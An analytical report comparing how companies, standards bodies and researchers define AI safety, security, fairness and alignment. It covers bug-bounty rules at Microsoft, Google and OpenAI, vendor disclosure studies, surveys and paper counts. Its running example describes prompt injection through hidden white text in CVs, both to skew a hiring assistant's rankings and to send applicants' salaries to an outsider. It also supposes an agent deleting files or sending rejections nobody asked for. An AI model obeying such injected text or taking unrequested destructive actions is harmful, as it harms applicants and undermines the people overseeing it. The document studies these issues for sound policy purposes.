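Disclosure ratings are all Low when the data or model is public. When both are confidential, disclosing the model is rated higher than disclosing the personal records it was trained on.

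The CV with white text is harder to rate, because it steals no data and only changes a ranking. In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the classification, Microsoft promised higher severity where a manipulated response feeds into decisions that affect other users, as happens with the CV. But Microsoft also wrote that injecting irrelevant information isn't a vulnerability, while injecting a command that makes the model do a completely different task is. The hidden lists of skills that Zhang and colleagues found in real CVs fall between the two. The current classification requires a "specific security impact" and lists influence over the output separately from data theft and privileged actions.

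The original classification had a third category, model manipulation, for poisoned data and tampered models. Microsoft removed this category from the bounty for its Copilot assistant in September 2025 to match the revised classification. A researcher who finds poisoned data would now probably have to report it under a more general heading, such as tampering.

Microsoft lists harmful content separately, in eleven categories that include hate speech, self-harm, election integrity and fairness. It doesn't rate the severity of these issues and decides only whether each one is in scope for investigation. It considers how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the system. The fairness category includes "behavior" that leads to unequal treatment or biased outcomes, so, unlike Cisco's content types, it would cover the unequal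 selection rates. Unintentional errors fit less well, because the category for false information requires an intent to deceive.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $250 and $30,000 for security flaws. A critical case of inference manipulation normally earns up to $8,000, and a content issue earns nothing. Researchers can still report content issues through the same portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the security impact. The label is odd, but the shared portal helps people who can't tell which kind of flaw they have found. The lack of severity ratings for content issues is a bigger problem. Inappropriate language and fairness are on the same unranked list, so an outsider can't tell which Microsoft would look at first.

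### Google's rules on jailbreaks, content and alignment

Google used to handle many AI reports through a program for abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature that needs protection against misuse. A technique for flooding Google Maps with fake reviews that escape detection would qualify, but a report that one business probably has fake ratings would not. Jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session were out of scope. Prompt injection was in scope if it affected a tool's response and that response was used in decisions about other people. This rule would have covered the white-text CV if Google had made the hiring assistant.

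In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Two of its engineering managers said that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" before then, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new rules direct concerns about content to each product's feedback function. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this function records details such as the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model.

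SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all out of scope. This is misleading for prompt injections, because *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, includes data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection. SecurityWeek presumably means prompts that affect only the person who types them. The meaning of "rogue" also varies, since an attacker causes these rogue actions, while OWASP's rogue agents can misbehave by themselves.

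Google's argument works well for most jailbreaks. If the remedy is to retrain the model, a security engineer can't do much with a single example. Rewards for offensive screenshots would also attract a great many reports. Invalid AI-generated submissions have already overwhelmed reviewers in Google's open-source bounty program, which stopped accepting product vulnerability reports as a result, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). But the argument is weaker for alignment, which Google groups with content. If an agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete, the problem is an action, and there may be no offensive text to report.

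Anthropic does pay for some jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a reward of up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. Participants need relevant experience and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The two companies' policies are easier to reconcile once it is clear who a jailbreak could harm. A jailbreak that produces insults mainly affects the person who asked for them, while one that helps someone make a weapon endangers other people.

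### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Most AI companies are much less explicit than Microsoft and Google. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 vendors from nine of Gartner's AI product categories. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for disclosure policies, and found documents for 168 vendors, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages. Two of the researchers independently coded a random sample of 100 and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). One then coded the rest.

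They sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) specify which AI reports they accept or offer another channel for them.
- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) have a policy or security contact but don't address AI flaws.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

Only seven of the 103 "restrictive" vendors explicitly refuse AI reports, so the label is misleading if it's read as deliberate refusal. The other 96 have no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI isn't necessarily refusing AI reports either. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw. The study's totals are also slightly inconsistent. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports must all have mentioned AI, which makes 53, five more than the study counts.

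Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper elsewhere gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but the counts work out to 45% and 14%. These percentages describe mentions in policies, and most vendors mention none of these flaws. Of all 264 vendors, only 5% accept reports about content safety. The counts are so small that two or three policy changes would considerably shift the shares for jailbreaks and hallucinations. The category "harmful or insecure output" also combines safety with security, and including security may have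 raised its share.

Vendors most often excluded AI flaws because the reporter couldn't demonstrate enough impact (eight vendors) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven). Vendors were most willing to accept flaws defined by the security goal they violate, such as unauthorized access to data. A vendor might therefore reject a report titled "jailbreak" but accept a report of the same flaw titled "access to another customer's data".

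To see whether the policies match the harm that AI causes in public, Piao and colleagues turned to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories. They linked 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% of these and misinformation 15%, for a total of 41%. Security attacks together with "lack of capability or robustness" made up 29%, but the second of these categories includes ordinary failures, so attacks alone must account for less. (The paper also gives 47% for toxic content and false information, which is hard to reconcile with the 41% for the broader categories that contain them.)

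The comparison shows that bounty programs leave out much of the harm the public hears about. It doesn't show how common each harm is, because public incident records are skewed, as they were for OWASP's ranking. It also doesn't show that bounties should cover content. Vendors may handle content problems through internal testing, which the study couldn't observe. Piao and colleagues recommend only that vendors monitor safety problems and provide a dedicated way to report them.

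### Separate routes with a connection

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has been developing a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that a single form for every incident would suit neither safety nor security specialists.

Investigating a security vulnerability requires information that investigating other AI harms does not. If a camera system fails to recognize people with certain facial features as human, investigators need to know whom it harmed and how. If people alter their faces to get past a security camera, investigators also need to know how easy the trick is, how many attackers know it and which other products share the weakness. A company can warn everyone about a trick that attackers already use widely, but it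 may need to keep a little-known one secret until it has a fix. Requiring this kind of detail in reports of robot accidents or human rights violations would obscure the facts that matter in those cases.

*When it comes to AI incidents* therefore proposes either extra fields for security incidents or a parallel process that stays compatible with the common framework. It also calls for a clear way to escalate a safety incident to a security team, because it may be unclear at first whether the incident reveals a vulnerability. For example, the applicant who learned a rival's salary asked an innocent question, but the next person could ask it to obtain private information. Security teams should also be able to refer reports to the people who handle safety incidents, such as when they find no poisoned data behind a skewed ranking.

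OpenAI has built something close to this. In the vendor study, it offered only an unpaid alternative channel for AI issues. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety and security teams can reroute reports to each other. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, apart from occasional private programs on particular harms such as biological risks.

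OpenAI's rewards for safety reports seem much smaller than those in its bug bounty program. According to the forum essay, the safety program had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and its payouts over the previous three months averaged $250. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the maximum bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The small number and size of the safety payments could mean that the systems are robust, that few people are looking or that OpenAI is strict about what qualifies. According to the essay, robust systems are the most likely explanation.

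### Three reports and where they go

Suppose one of these three companies made the hiring assistant, and a researcher sent in three reports. One describes data theft, in which hidden text in a CV makes the assistant send other applicants' salaries to an outsider. Another describes the biased ranking, with its unequal selection rates. The last describes a harmful act that nobody prompted: while sorting messages, the assistant sent rejections to every applicant still under consideration. The published rules suggest these destinations:

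| Report | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Security team; Critical if the recruiter doesn't have to click | AI bounty, up to $15,000 | Safety bounty, if the attack works at least half the time |
| Biased ranking | Same portal, as "AI derived harm"; no severity rating or bounty | Feedback inside the product; no bounty | No listed category; possible case-by-case review |
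| Unprompted rejections | Probably "AI derived harm", though no category describes it | Probably feedback inside the product, as an alignment issue | Safety bounty, if the harm is plausible and material |

All three companies accept reports of data theft, but OpenAI lists it under safety, while Microsoft and Google treat it as security. OpenAI's threshold of a 50% success rate helps its staff reproduce the flaw. The forum essay's objection that this is too high is reasonable, because an attacker who submitted a thousand CVs would succeed about ten times with a method that worked 1% of the time.

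Google would probably be the least likely to accept a report of the biased ranking. Product feedback records the context of one exchange, which wouldn't reveal the gap, just as Gartner's monitoring wouldn't. A rejected applicant also can't use the feedback function in the recruiter's software because they have no account. OpenAI might consider the report if it showed a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy, but the applicant, not the recruiter using the software, is the one harmed. Companies don't have to set these limits. Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner gives bounty hunters a sample query for testing its AI for bias.

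OpenAI has the clearest route for reporting the unprompted rejections, because its program accepts harmful agent actions that don't fit its other categories. But the rejections are hard to reproduce, and five vendors in the study excluded AI flaws that researchers couldn't reproduce reliably. If the assistant makes such a rejection in one run out of 200, a researcher would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

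The researcher may also not know whom to tell. If a small vendor built the assistant on another company's model, the flaw could be in the model or in the permissions the vendor gave it. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but an outsider often can't see which model a product uses. The vendor is probably the better place to start, because it can require a recruiter's approval for rejections before anyone has worked out why the assistant sent them.

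## What the frameworks share and where they differ

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI would each handle a report of a biased ranking differently, and the other frameworks differ at least as much. The table compares all six frameworks by what they group together, the cause of harm they assume, the test they call for and who is responsible. It also gives the meaning of "safety" and "alignment" in each.

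| | Groups together | Cause of harm | Test | Who acts | "Safety" | "Alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Accidents, attackers, biased data and people | Documented evaluations; a required result only for safety | Each organization assigns roles | No danger to life, health, property or the environment | Not a characteristic |
| IBM | Risks, sorted by origin | Varies by risk | Rarely specified | Developers, governments and others; the Atlas leaves it open | Prevention of built-in faults and unintended effects | Mostly acceptable output; sometimes an agent's goals |
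| KPMG and Gartner | Ten pillars (KPMG); trust, risk and security (Gartner) | Bad actors, errors and accidents | Red team or penetration test; fairness check against the client's own tolerance (KPMG) | The client (KPMG); users and providers (Gartner) | A pillar that includes hallucinations and prompt injection (KPMG) | Fit with the client's values (KPMG) |
| Cisco | Attacks and harmful content | An attacker | Each jailbreak method against each type of content | "Organizations" | Ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behavior, in line with human values | Part of safety; in the entries, goals that an attacker corrupts |
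| Frontier developers | A few catastrophic risks | Thieves, malicious users and the model itself | Capability evaluations against thresholds | The developer | Prevention of severe harm | Behavior the developer intends, under human oversight |
| Vulnerability rules | Flaws that outsiders can report | Usually an attacker | A demonstration the vendor can reproduce | The vendor | At OpenAI, harm that doesn't count as a security flaw | At Google, a matter for product feedback |

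All six frameworks deal with attackers in some way, and none sets a number, such as a selection ratio, at which unequal treatment becomes unacceptable. Otherwise, they have less in common than their shared vocabulary suggests. For example, the hiring assistant with unequal selection rates may be safe by NIST's definition, since it doesn't endanger anyone's life, health or property, but it is unsafe by Cisco's definition because it is unfair. A frontier developer could call the underlying model safe without having looked at hiring. An employer who heard all three judgments might think the experts disagreed about the assistant, but the judgments differ because each relies on a different definition of "safe".

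### Three patterns

Readers can quickly see how a framework combines problems by crossing out one of its words and checking what else they would have to delete.

NIST's framework and KPMG's guide each put separate parts under one label. Removing fairness from either document would take out a definition and its related checks but leave nearly all the security material in place. An organization can therefore assign each part to the right specialist.

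Other documents pair two terms. One of Microsoft's six principles is "privacy and security", and Cisco's title joins security to safety. A rule on who may open applicants' files serves both privacy and security, so if Microsoft removed "privacy" from its list, it would be unclear whether the rule should go too. Pairing does little harm when each term keeps its own definition, as in NIST's "secure and resilient". Without separate definitions, a company can work only on the term it knows how to address and report progress on both.

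A framework can also apply one field's method to another field's problem. Cisco's definition of safety includes fairness, but the entries in its framework describe attackers' goals, so none would need to change if the word "fairly" were removed from the definition. Another example is the severity scoring that gives a chatbot's hateful answer a zero.

A method designed for one kind of harm can be applied to another as long as it doesn't depend on what causes the harm. The limits on agents' access that OWASP and the frontier developers recommend meet this condition. A list of attackers' objectives helps only when there is an attacker, and a content filter only when there is content to block.

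Several frameworks don't fit neatly as either a pair or a stretch. Cisco's is both. IBM's Atlas keeps most risks in separate entries but groups several unlike ones under "value alignment". Gartner promises fairness in its definition but lists no technique specifically for it, so there is no part to separate and no method to stretch. Frontier frameworks mostly narrow the word "safety" instead of mixing it with anything, and readers may wrongly assume it still covers everything it covers elsewhere.

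### When researchers do the merging

Six cases chosen for contrast can't show how common these patterns are. Larger studies of AI documents should help, but many of them also merge terms.

In *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), an interview from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Fjeld recalled that a new set of ethical principles seemed to appear every other day in early 2018. She recognized "some recurring vocabulary" and wondered how similar the documents really were. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents, identified 47 principles and sorted them into eight themes, including "safety and security". It also described differences in how the documents interpreted the principles, which the list of themes alone does not show.

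Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents and found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Neither safety nor security is among the five by name. Their sources included a political party, a professional society and a government advisory board, so the review is better evidence about AI ethics in general than about companies.

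*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews of AI ethics principles. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu examined 27 sets of principles in 2018 and kept safety and security separate. Corrêa and colleagues examined 200 documents in 2023 and put reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness in one category. The reviews covered different documents, but their categories also depended on the reviewers' choices. Zeng's team picked its keywords by hand. Attard-Frost and colleagues chose fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency before examining 47 guidelines, so security could not have emerged as a theme, however often it came up. Laine and colleagues added three principles that none of the 93 articles they reviewed explicitly mentioned.

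Papademas and colleagues combined safety, security and non-maleficence into a single category. A document about encrypting medical records and one about keeping robots away from factory workers would appear to agree in a count based on that category.

Microsoft was already pairing such terms in 2018, so researchers didn't invent the practice. But finding out who combined the terms requires checking the original wording, because a count of themes can't show it. The ten reviews agree more clearly on what is missing, since none has alignment among its main themes. The closest are Fjeld and colleagues' theme on human control of technology and Zeng's team's theme on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

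### Larger samples and rougher methods

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, a far larger sample than in any of those reviews. A language model filled in a questionnaire for each company, using only what its public documents stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. The companies could correct and add to the results, but the report thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices.

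The report mainly found that many companies frame responsible AI as risk management, "especially data security, privacy, and compliance", more than as fairness. More companies reported impact assessments, which study a system's likely effects, for data protection (about 18%) and privacy (14%) than for human rights (7%) and ethics (5%). European data protection law already requires some of these assessments, so the gap may partly reflect legal duties. Only 9% of companies reported any control to reduce bias. Of the 447 companies that said they use AI in human resources, about 33 (7.4%) said they consult diversity staff or follow a diversity process on AI projects. As the report acknowledges, companies may do more than their public documents show.

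The study itself has a combined "safety and security" category, but divides it into data security and system security, so nothing in it is specifically about safety. The study also gives two figures for the share of companies that follow a named AI governance framework, 13% and 28.7%. The 13% figure fits the accompanying remark that nearly nine in ten companies name none. The 28.7% figure may be a copying error, since the same number appears a few pages later for human oversight. Among companies that name a framework, more than half name the EU's AI Act and 12% name NIST's framework. If the 13% figure is right, that 12% is only around 50 companies in the whole sample.

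Counting words is an even cruder method, because it shows how often companies use a word but not what they mean by it. *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) used text-mining software on 160 company documents from 14 sectors. "Ethical" appeared 216 times and "integrity" 211 times, but "misinformation" appeared only 19 times and "disclosure" 14 times. "Privacy" appeared 227 times in the documents from legal services alone. "Integrity" could refer to honest conduct, accurate research or data that nobody has tampered with, and only the last is a security property.

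The sample also includes texts that are not guidelines. Where a company had no official policy, Jiao and colleagues accepted other statements on its website or media interviews with its leaders. Their list includes a news story about Apple restricting ChatGPT and a page about a product that stops people from slipping through a door behind someone else. For DPZ&T, a Brazilian advertising agency, they list an article about Domino's Pizza, whose stock symbol is DPZ. The word counts are therefore weak evidence about policy, though they may be some evidence of how companies talk in public.

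### Different words for different readers

A smaller study gives the best evidence on vocabulary because it separates the types of document. For the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, went through more than 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, using the latest versions available on July 31, 2025. They recorded which topics each company covered in its financial reports, its sustainability reports and its AI reports or policies:

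| Topic | Financial reports | Sustainability reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal noncompliance and liability | 82% | 8% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity breaches, data loss and IT failure | 78% | 10% | 10% |
| Effects on privacy, data protection and security | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Fairness, bias and discrimination | 36% | 22% | 44% |
| Need for human oversight | 10% | 14% | 32% |

Companies discuss cybersecurity mostly in financial reports and fairness most often in AI reports. The percentages seem to be shares of all 50 companies, including those with no AI report, which would lower every figure in the last column. But missing reports can't explain the gap. At least 26 companies must have had an AI report or policy, because 52% made a commitment to responsible AI in one. No more than about one in five of those companies covered cybersecurity risk there.

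The drop from 78% to 10% overstates the difference because the cybersecurity row counts only risks to the company itself. A company whose AI report discussed protecting users' data would appear instead in the row on privacy, data protection and security. Since that row combines three subjects, we can't tell how many of the 40% wrote about security.

Allison-Hope and colleagues counted a topic as covered even if a company only named it, and they included borderline cases. They describe their results as "directional not precise", and their sample leans toward very large companies. In that sample, 80% of technology companies covered fairness, compared with 48% of the others. This may help explain why fairness looks less prominent in the UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation study, where most companies are outside technology.

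US filings show in more detail what companies tell investors. Public companies must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including a section on the most significant risks to their business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings for AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

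They then sorted 444 sentences from 50 companies by hand. The sample consisted of the ten largest technology companies, 20 chosen at random and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. An average filing had eleven sentences on legal risks, eight on competition and five on risks to society. Their scheme has a joint heading for privacy and security, but it also keeps the two apart one level down, so the counts can be separated:

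- 27 companies mentioned people using AI for cyberattacks or other serious harm.
- 15 mentioned weaknesses in AI systems or attacks on them.
- 14 mentioned AI exposing private information.
- 10 mentioned AI that performs worse for some groups.
- 3 mentioned unfair discrimination or misrepresentation.

When these companies connect AI with security, they more often worry about criminals who use AI than about someone tricking their own systems with hidden white text. The largest technology companies also tended to attribute social harms to third parties, such as people who misuse their models, and rarely acknowledged their own role. Shareholders can sue over a filing, so this is understandable, but it makes filings a poor guide to what causes the harms.

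The scheme had categories for AI that pursues its own goals and for dangerous capabilities, but no company was counted in either. The sample included Alphabet and NVIDIA, which both now have frontier frameworks, Alphabet through Google DeepMind. A keyword search can miss relevant sentences, and 50 companies is a small sample, but it seems a company can treat a danger as potentially catastrophic in one document and leave it out of another.

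The most likely reason for these differences is that each document has different readers. Investors want to know what could cost the company money, such as a data breach or a lawsuit. Customers, employees and critics are more likely to ask how the system treats people. Legal duties encourage the same differences, and these studies can't separate the two influences. The six cases fit this explanation fairly well. For example, Cisco wrote for security teams and described attackers, while KPMG wrote for nearly every department of a client and offered ten pillars.

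An employer that wants to check the hiring assistant's vendor should therefore read more than one of its documents. The vendor's financial report is more likely to contain a warning about breaches, and its AI report is more likely to contain a commitment to fairness. Neither is likely to include the selection rates, because Allison-Hope and colleagues found that companies describe AI's effects on people almost entirely in words rather than figures.

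## Does shared vocabulary misdirect effort?

A label misdirects effort when money or staff go to one problem because the label made it look like another. Suppose the employer with the hiring assistant budgets $50,000 for "responsible AI" and spends it all on software that catches hidden text in CVs. The label misdirected the money if managers thought the software would also deal with unequal selection rates, because the budget put both problems under that heading. It did not if they understood the difference and decided that cheating was more urgent.

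Showing that shared vocabulary misdirects effort would take evidence of what organizations spend and why. Most of the available evidence is about things that are easier to observe. Surveys ask managers which risks they consider important and which they are working to reduce, and researchers count the measures and papers on each subject. Neither kind of evidence establishes how organizations spend their money, because a company can rank fairness first and have many fairness metrics, but ignore the results and spend its whole budget on security.

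### An average of 76

Averaging is probably the simplest way for a shared label to hide a neglected problem. A vendor might, for example, score the hiring assistant out of 100 on four parts of "trustworthy AI" and promise to fix any product with an average below 75. If the assistant gets 95 each for security, privacy and content safety but 20 for fairness, its average is about 76, so it passes. The vendor could then raise the average to 80 by bringing the three good scores up to 100, without any work on fairness. A minimum for each score would prevent this.

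Real scores can also be hard to interpret. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) rates companies' responsible AI programs on four levels of maturity, and reports that the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. The rating covers strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on AI agents. McKinsey discusses these areas separately, which is better than giving only an average, but none is specifically about security or fairness. A higher rating therefore doesn't show which harms a company has become better at preventing.

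### Relevant risks and mitigated risks

McKinsey's survey also asked about individual risks. About 500 organizations responded in December 2025 and January 2026, through people who work on AI governance, risk or investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field from a Stanford University institute, compares the answers with those from the previous survey. It labels the two surveys 2024 and 2025:

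| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2024 | Mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | Not asked | 44% | Not asked | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |

Nearly three times as many organizations say they mitigate cybersecurity risks as say they mitigate unfairness. But most of those that do nothing about fairness apparently don't consider it a relevant risk. If a label were misleading organizations in the most straightforward way, many would say that fairness matters but neglect it because they thought their security work covered it. The gap between the share that consider a risk relevant and the share that mitigate it is only eight points for fairness, compared with eleven for cybersecurity.

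Shared vocabulary could still misdirect effort. A label could influence which risks managers consider relevant, and a company that mistook a security control for a fairness control would tell McKinsey that it was mitigating unfairness.

Between the two surveys, mitigation of unfairness fell by seven points and mitigation of cybersecurity risks rose by eight. Effort could have moved from one to the other, but the samples also differ. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier one as covering more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. If both samples were random, chance alone would be unlikely to produce changes this large, but a different mix of industries might.

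McKinsey writes that the gap between awareness and action is especially large for intellectual property and privacy. In Stanford HAI's figures, the gap is larger for explainability (13 points) and largest for autonomous or unintended actions (15 points). This last category is the closest on the list to alignment, though an attacker can also cause unintended actions.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer and larger McKinsey survey, with 1,719 respondents in May and June. The survey splits cybersecurity into "AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities" and "AI-driven social engineering" (using AI to trick people). Both seem to describe criminals who use AI. An employer could truthfully say it was mitigating both without testing whether white text in a CV changes the hiring assistant's rankings.

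Other surveys combine risks that McKinsey separates. Cybersecurity Dive reports a single figure from a KPMG survey, in which 75% of senior executives at big companies were concerned about AI's risks to cybersecurity and privacy. McKinsey's separate figures of 72% and 54% suggest that the two concerns are not equally common.

Spending would be the best evidence, but Stanford HAI reports only a total for responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Of companies with revenue of $30 billion or more, 41% planned to spend at least $25 million. These figures don't separate spending on security from spending on fairness, so the umbrella term makes misdirected effort hard to detect.

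Information security most often has primary responsibility for AI governance, at 21% of organizations, followed by risk and compliance at 19% and dedicated AI governance roles at 17%. A security team might well look for an attacker behind every problem. The published results don't show whether companies that put security in charge do less about fairness than similar companies that don't.

### What practitioners rank first

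*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) compares four surveys in which people who work on AI ranked the principles of responsible AI. Privacy came first in all four. Fairness was among the higher priorities in the surveys from 2022 and 2023, but ranked below reliability, safety and accountability in those from 2024 and 2025.

Deng and colleagues think the differences probably reflect who took part and in what setting, although the dates suggest a decline. Other studies in their review suggest the opposite trend. Before 2023, practitioners often tested for unfairness only after a public incident or because one employee cared about it, but later studies describe established procedures.

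One of the four surveys also included the public. Practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while the public leaned toward safety and privacy. An employer's AI team and its job applicants may therefore disagree about what to fix first, even if they understand the words the same way.

A high ranking doesn't guarantee that any work gets done. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, healthcare and human resources in which organizations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. For the hiring assistant, the vendor's contract could include a fairness clause while nobody computes the selection rates. The people who neglected this work may still have understood what fairness meant.

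### Measures without thresholds

Fairness does much better in research on measurement. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers, in a search that ended in early 2024. They found the following shares, with some measures counted under more than one principle:

- fairness, 46%
- transparency, 21%
- privacy, 14%
- trust, 11%

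Seven other principles share roughly the remaining tenth. One of them is responsibility, which is a little awkward for a field called responsible AI.

These percentages don't show how much work went into each subject. Fairness has many competing definitions, and one paper can turn several of them into formulas. The comparison also leaves out security, which isn't among the eleven principles that Rismani and colleagues took from Jobin and colleagues' review. Still, a shortage of fairness measures can't be the main reason that only 22% of organizations mitigate unfairness.

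Part of the reason might be a shortage of thresholds. Rismani and colleagues found that many measures come with little guidance on what result should lead to a change in the system. US employment law is unusual in having a numerical threshold, a ratio of 0.80 between selection rates, and federal agencies are withdrawing some of the guidance around it. Without a threshold, an employer can measure a gap in selection rates and still not know whether to spend anything on closing it.

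### The growth of safety research

Silva's November 2026 count of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 shows a large shift in research attention. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which reached 1,213 (6.0%).

These figures depend on Silva's definitions. Safety covers work to align, interpret or secure highly capable AI against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Ethics covers work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. For example, a paper on extracting private data from a language model counts as safety, while one on training a model without exposing private data counts as ethics. Silva chose this narrow definition of safety because it matches the one in frontier developers' policies.

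The definitions probably account for some of the growth. Silva counts research on resisting attacks as "reliability" if it concerns a narrow image classifier, but as "safety" if it concerns a large language model. Researchers who kept working on attacks but switched from image classifiers to large language models would therefore have been counted as moving into safety.

A language model did the coding, using only titles and abstracts. In the first stage, it sorted all the papers and kept 8,374 that seemed to be about safety or ethics. In the second, a related model reread those and removed the ones in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 6,408. A model from another company repeated both stages on samples. Its decisions matched the original coding closely on which papers to keep in the first stage (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89) but only moderately on which to remove in the second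 (0.46). A human then judged the disagreements and sided with the original coding in 96 of 131 cases. This check would not catch papers that both companies' models misread.

Safety led ethics by only 69 papers in 2025, so somewhat different coding could reverse the order. The rise from 34 papers to 1,282 is far too large for differences in coding to explain. Safety's lead is more secure at the seven conferences on machine learning and language, where Silva counted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

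Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, so safety didn't grow by shrinking ethics in absolute terms. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition, but we can't tell from a count of papers.

Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. A donor who gave to "AI safety" to prevent bioweapons might be disappointed by this split. But interpretability may help prevent several kinds of catastrophe, and the count excludes company reports and workshop papers, where much of the work on the second group of topics may appear.

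Silva also found that safety papers rarely discuss race, partly because of a rule that classifies most research on social bias as ethics. A separate check of the wording in abstracts, which doesn't depend on that rule, found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that two safety measures, toxicity filters and alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. A safety team that read only papers labeled "safety" could therefore miss a fault in its own work.

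Stanford HAI also counted papers, using keyword searches at six conferences, and found 641 on "security and safety" in 2025, compared with 462 on fairness and bias. Because it merges security with safety, its count can't show which of the two grew. It also found that responsible AI's share of papers at the large general conferences has stayed at around 8% since 2019. Silva's safety category could still grow thirteenfold over the same period because it is much narrower and started from almost nothing.

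### Two groups of researchers

Some critics of AI safety research argue that concern about unlikely but enormous disasters takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalized people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The critics blame priorities more than vocabulary for misdirecting effort.

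Roytburg and Miller measure how separate safety and ethics researchers are, but don't test the argument. Using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, they find that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group. Given the sizes of the two groups, roughly half would do so if researchers ignored the boundary.

The separation may be less complete than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by whether they contained keywords typical of safety or of ethics, then sorted authors by their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record. The published percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation leaves these authors out or assigns them to one side. Because the study relies on keywords, it also partly measures who uses which words.

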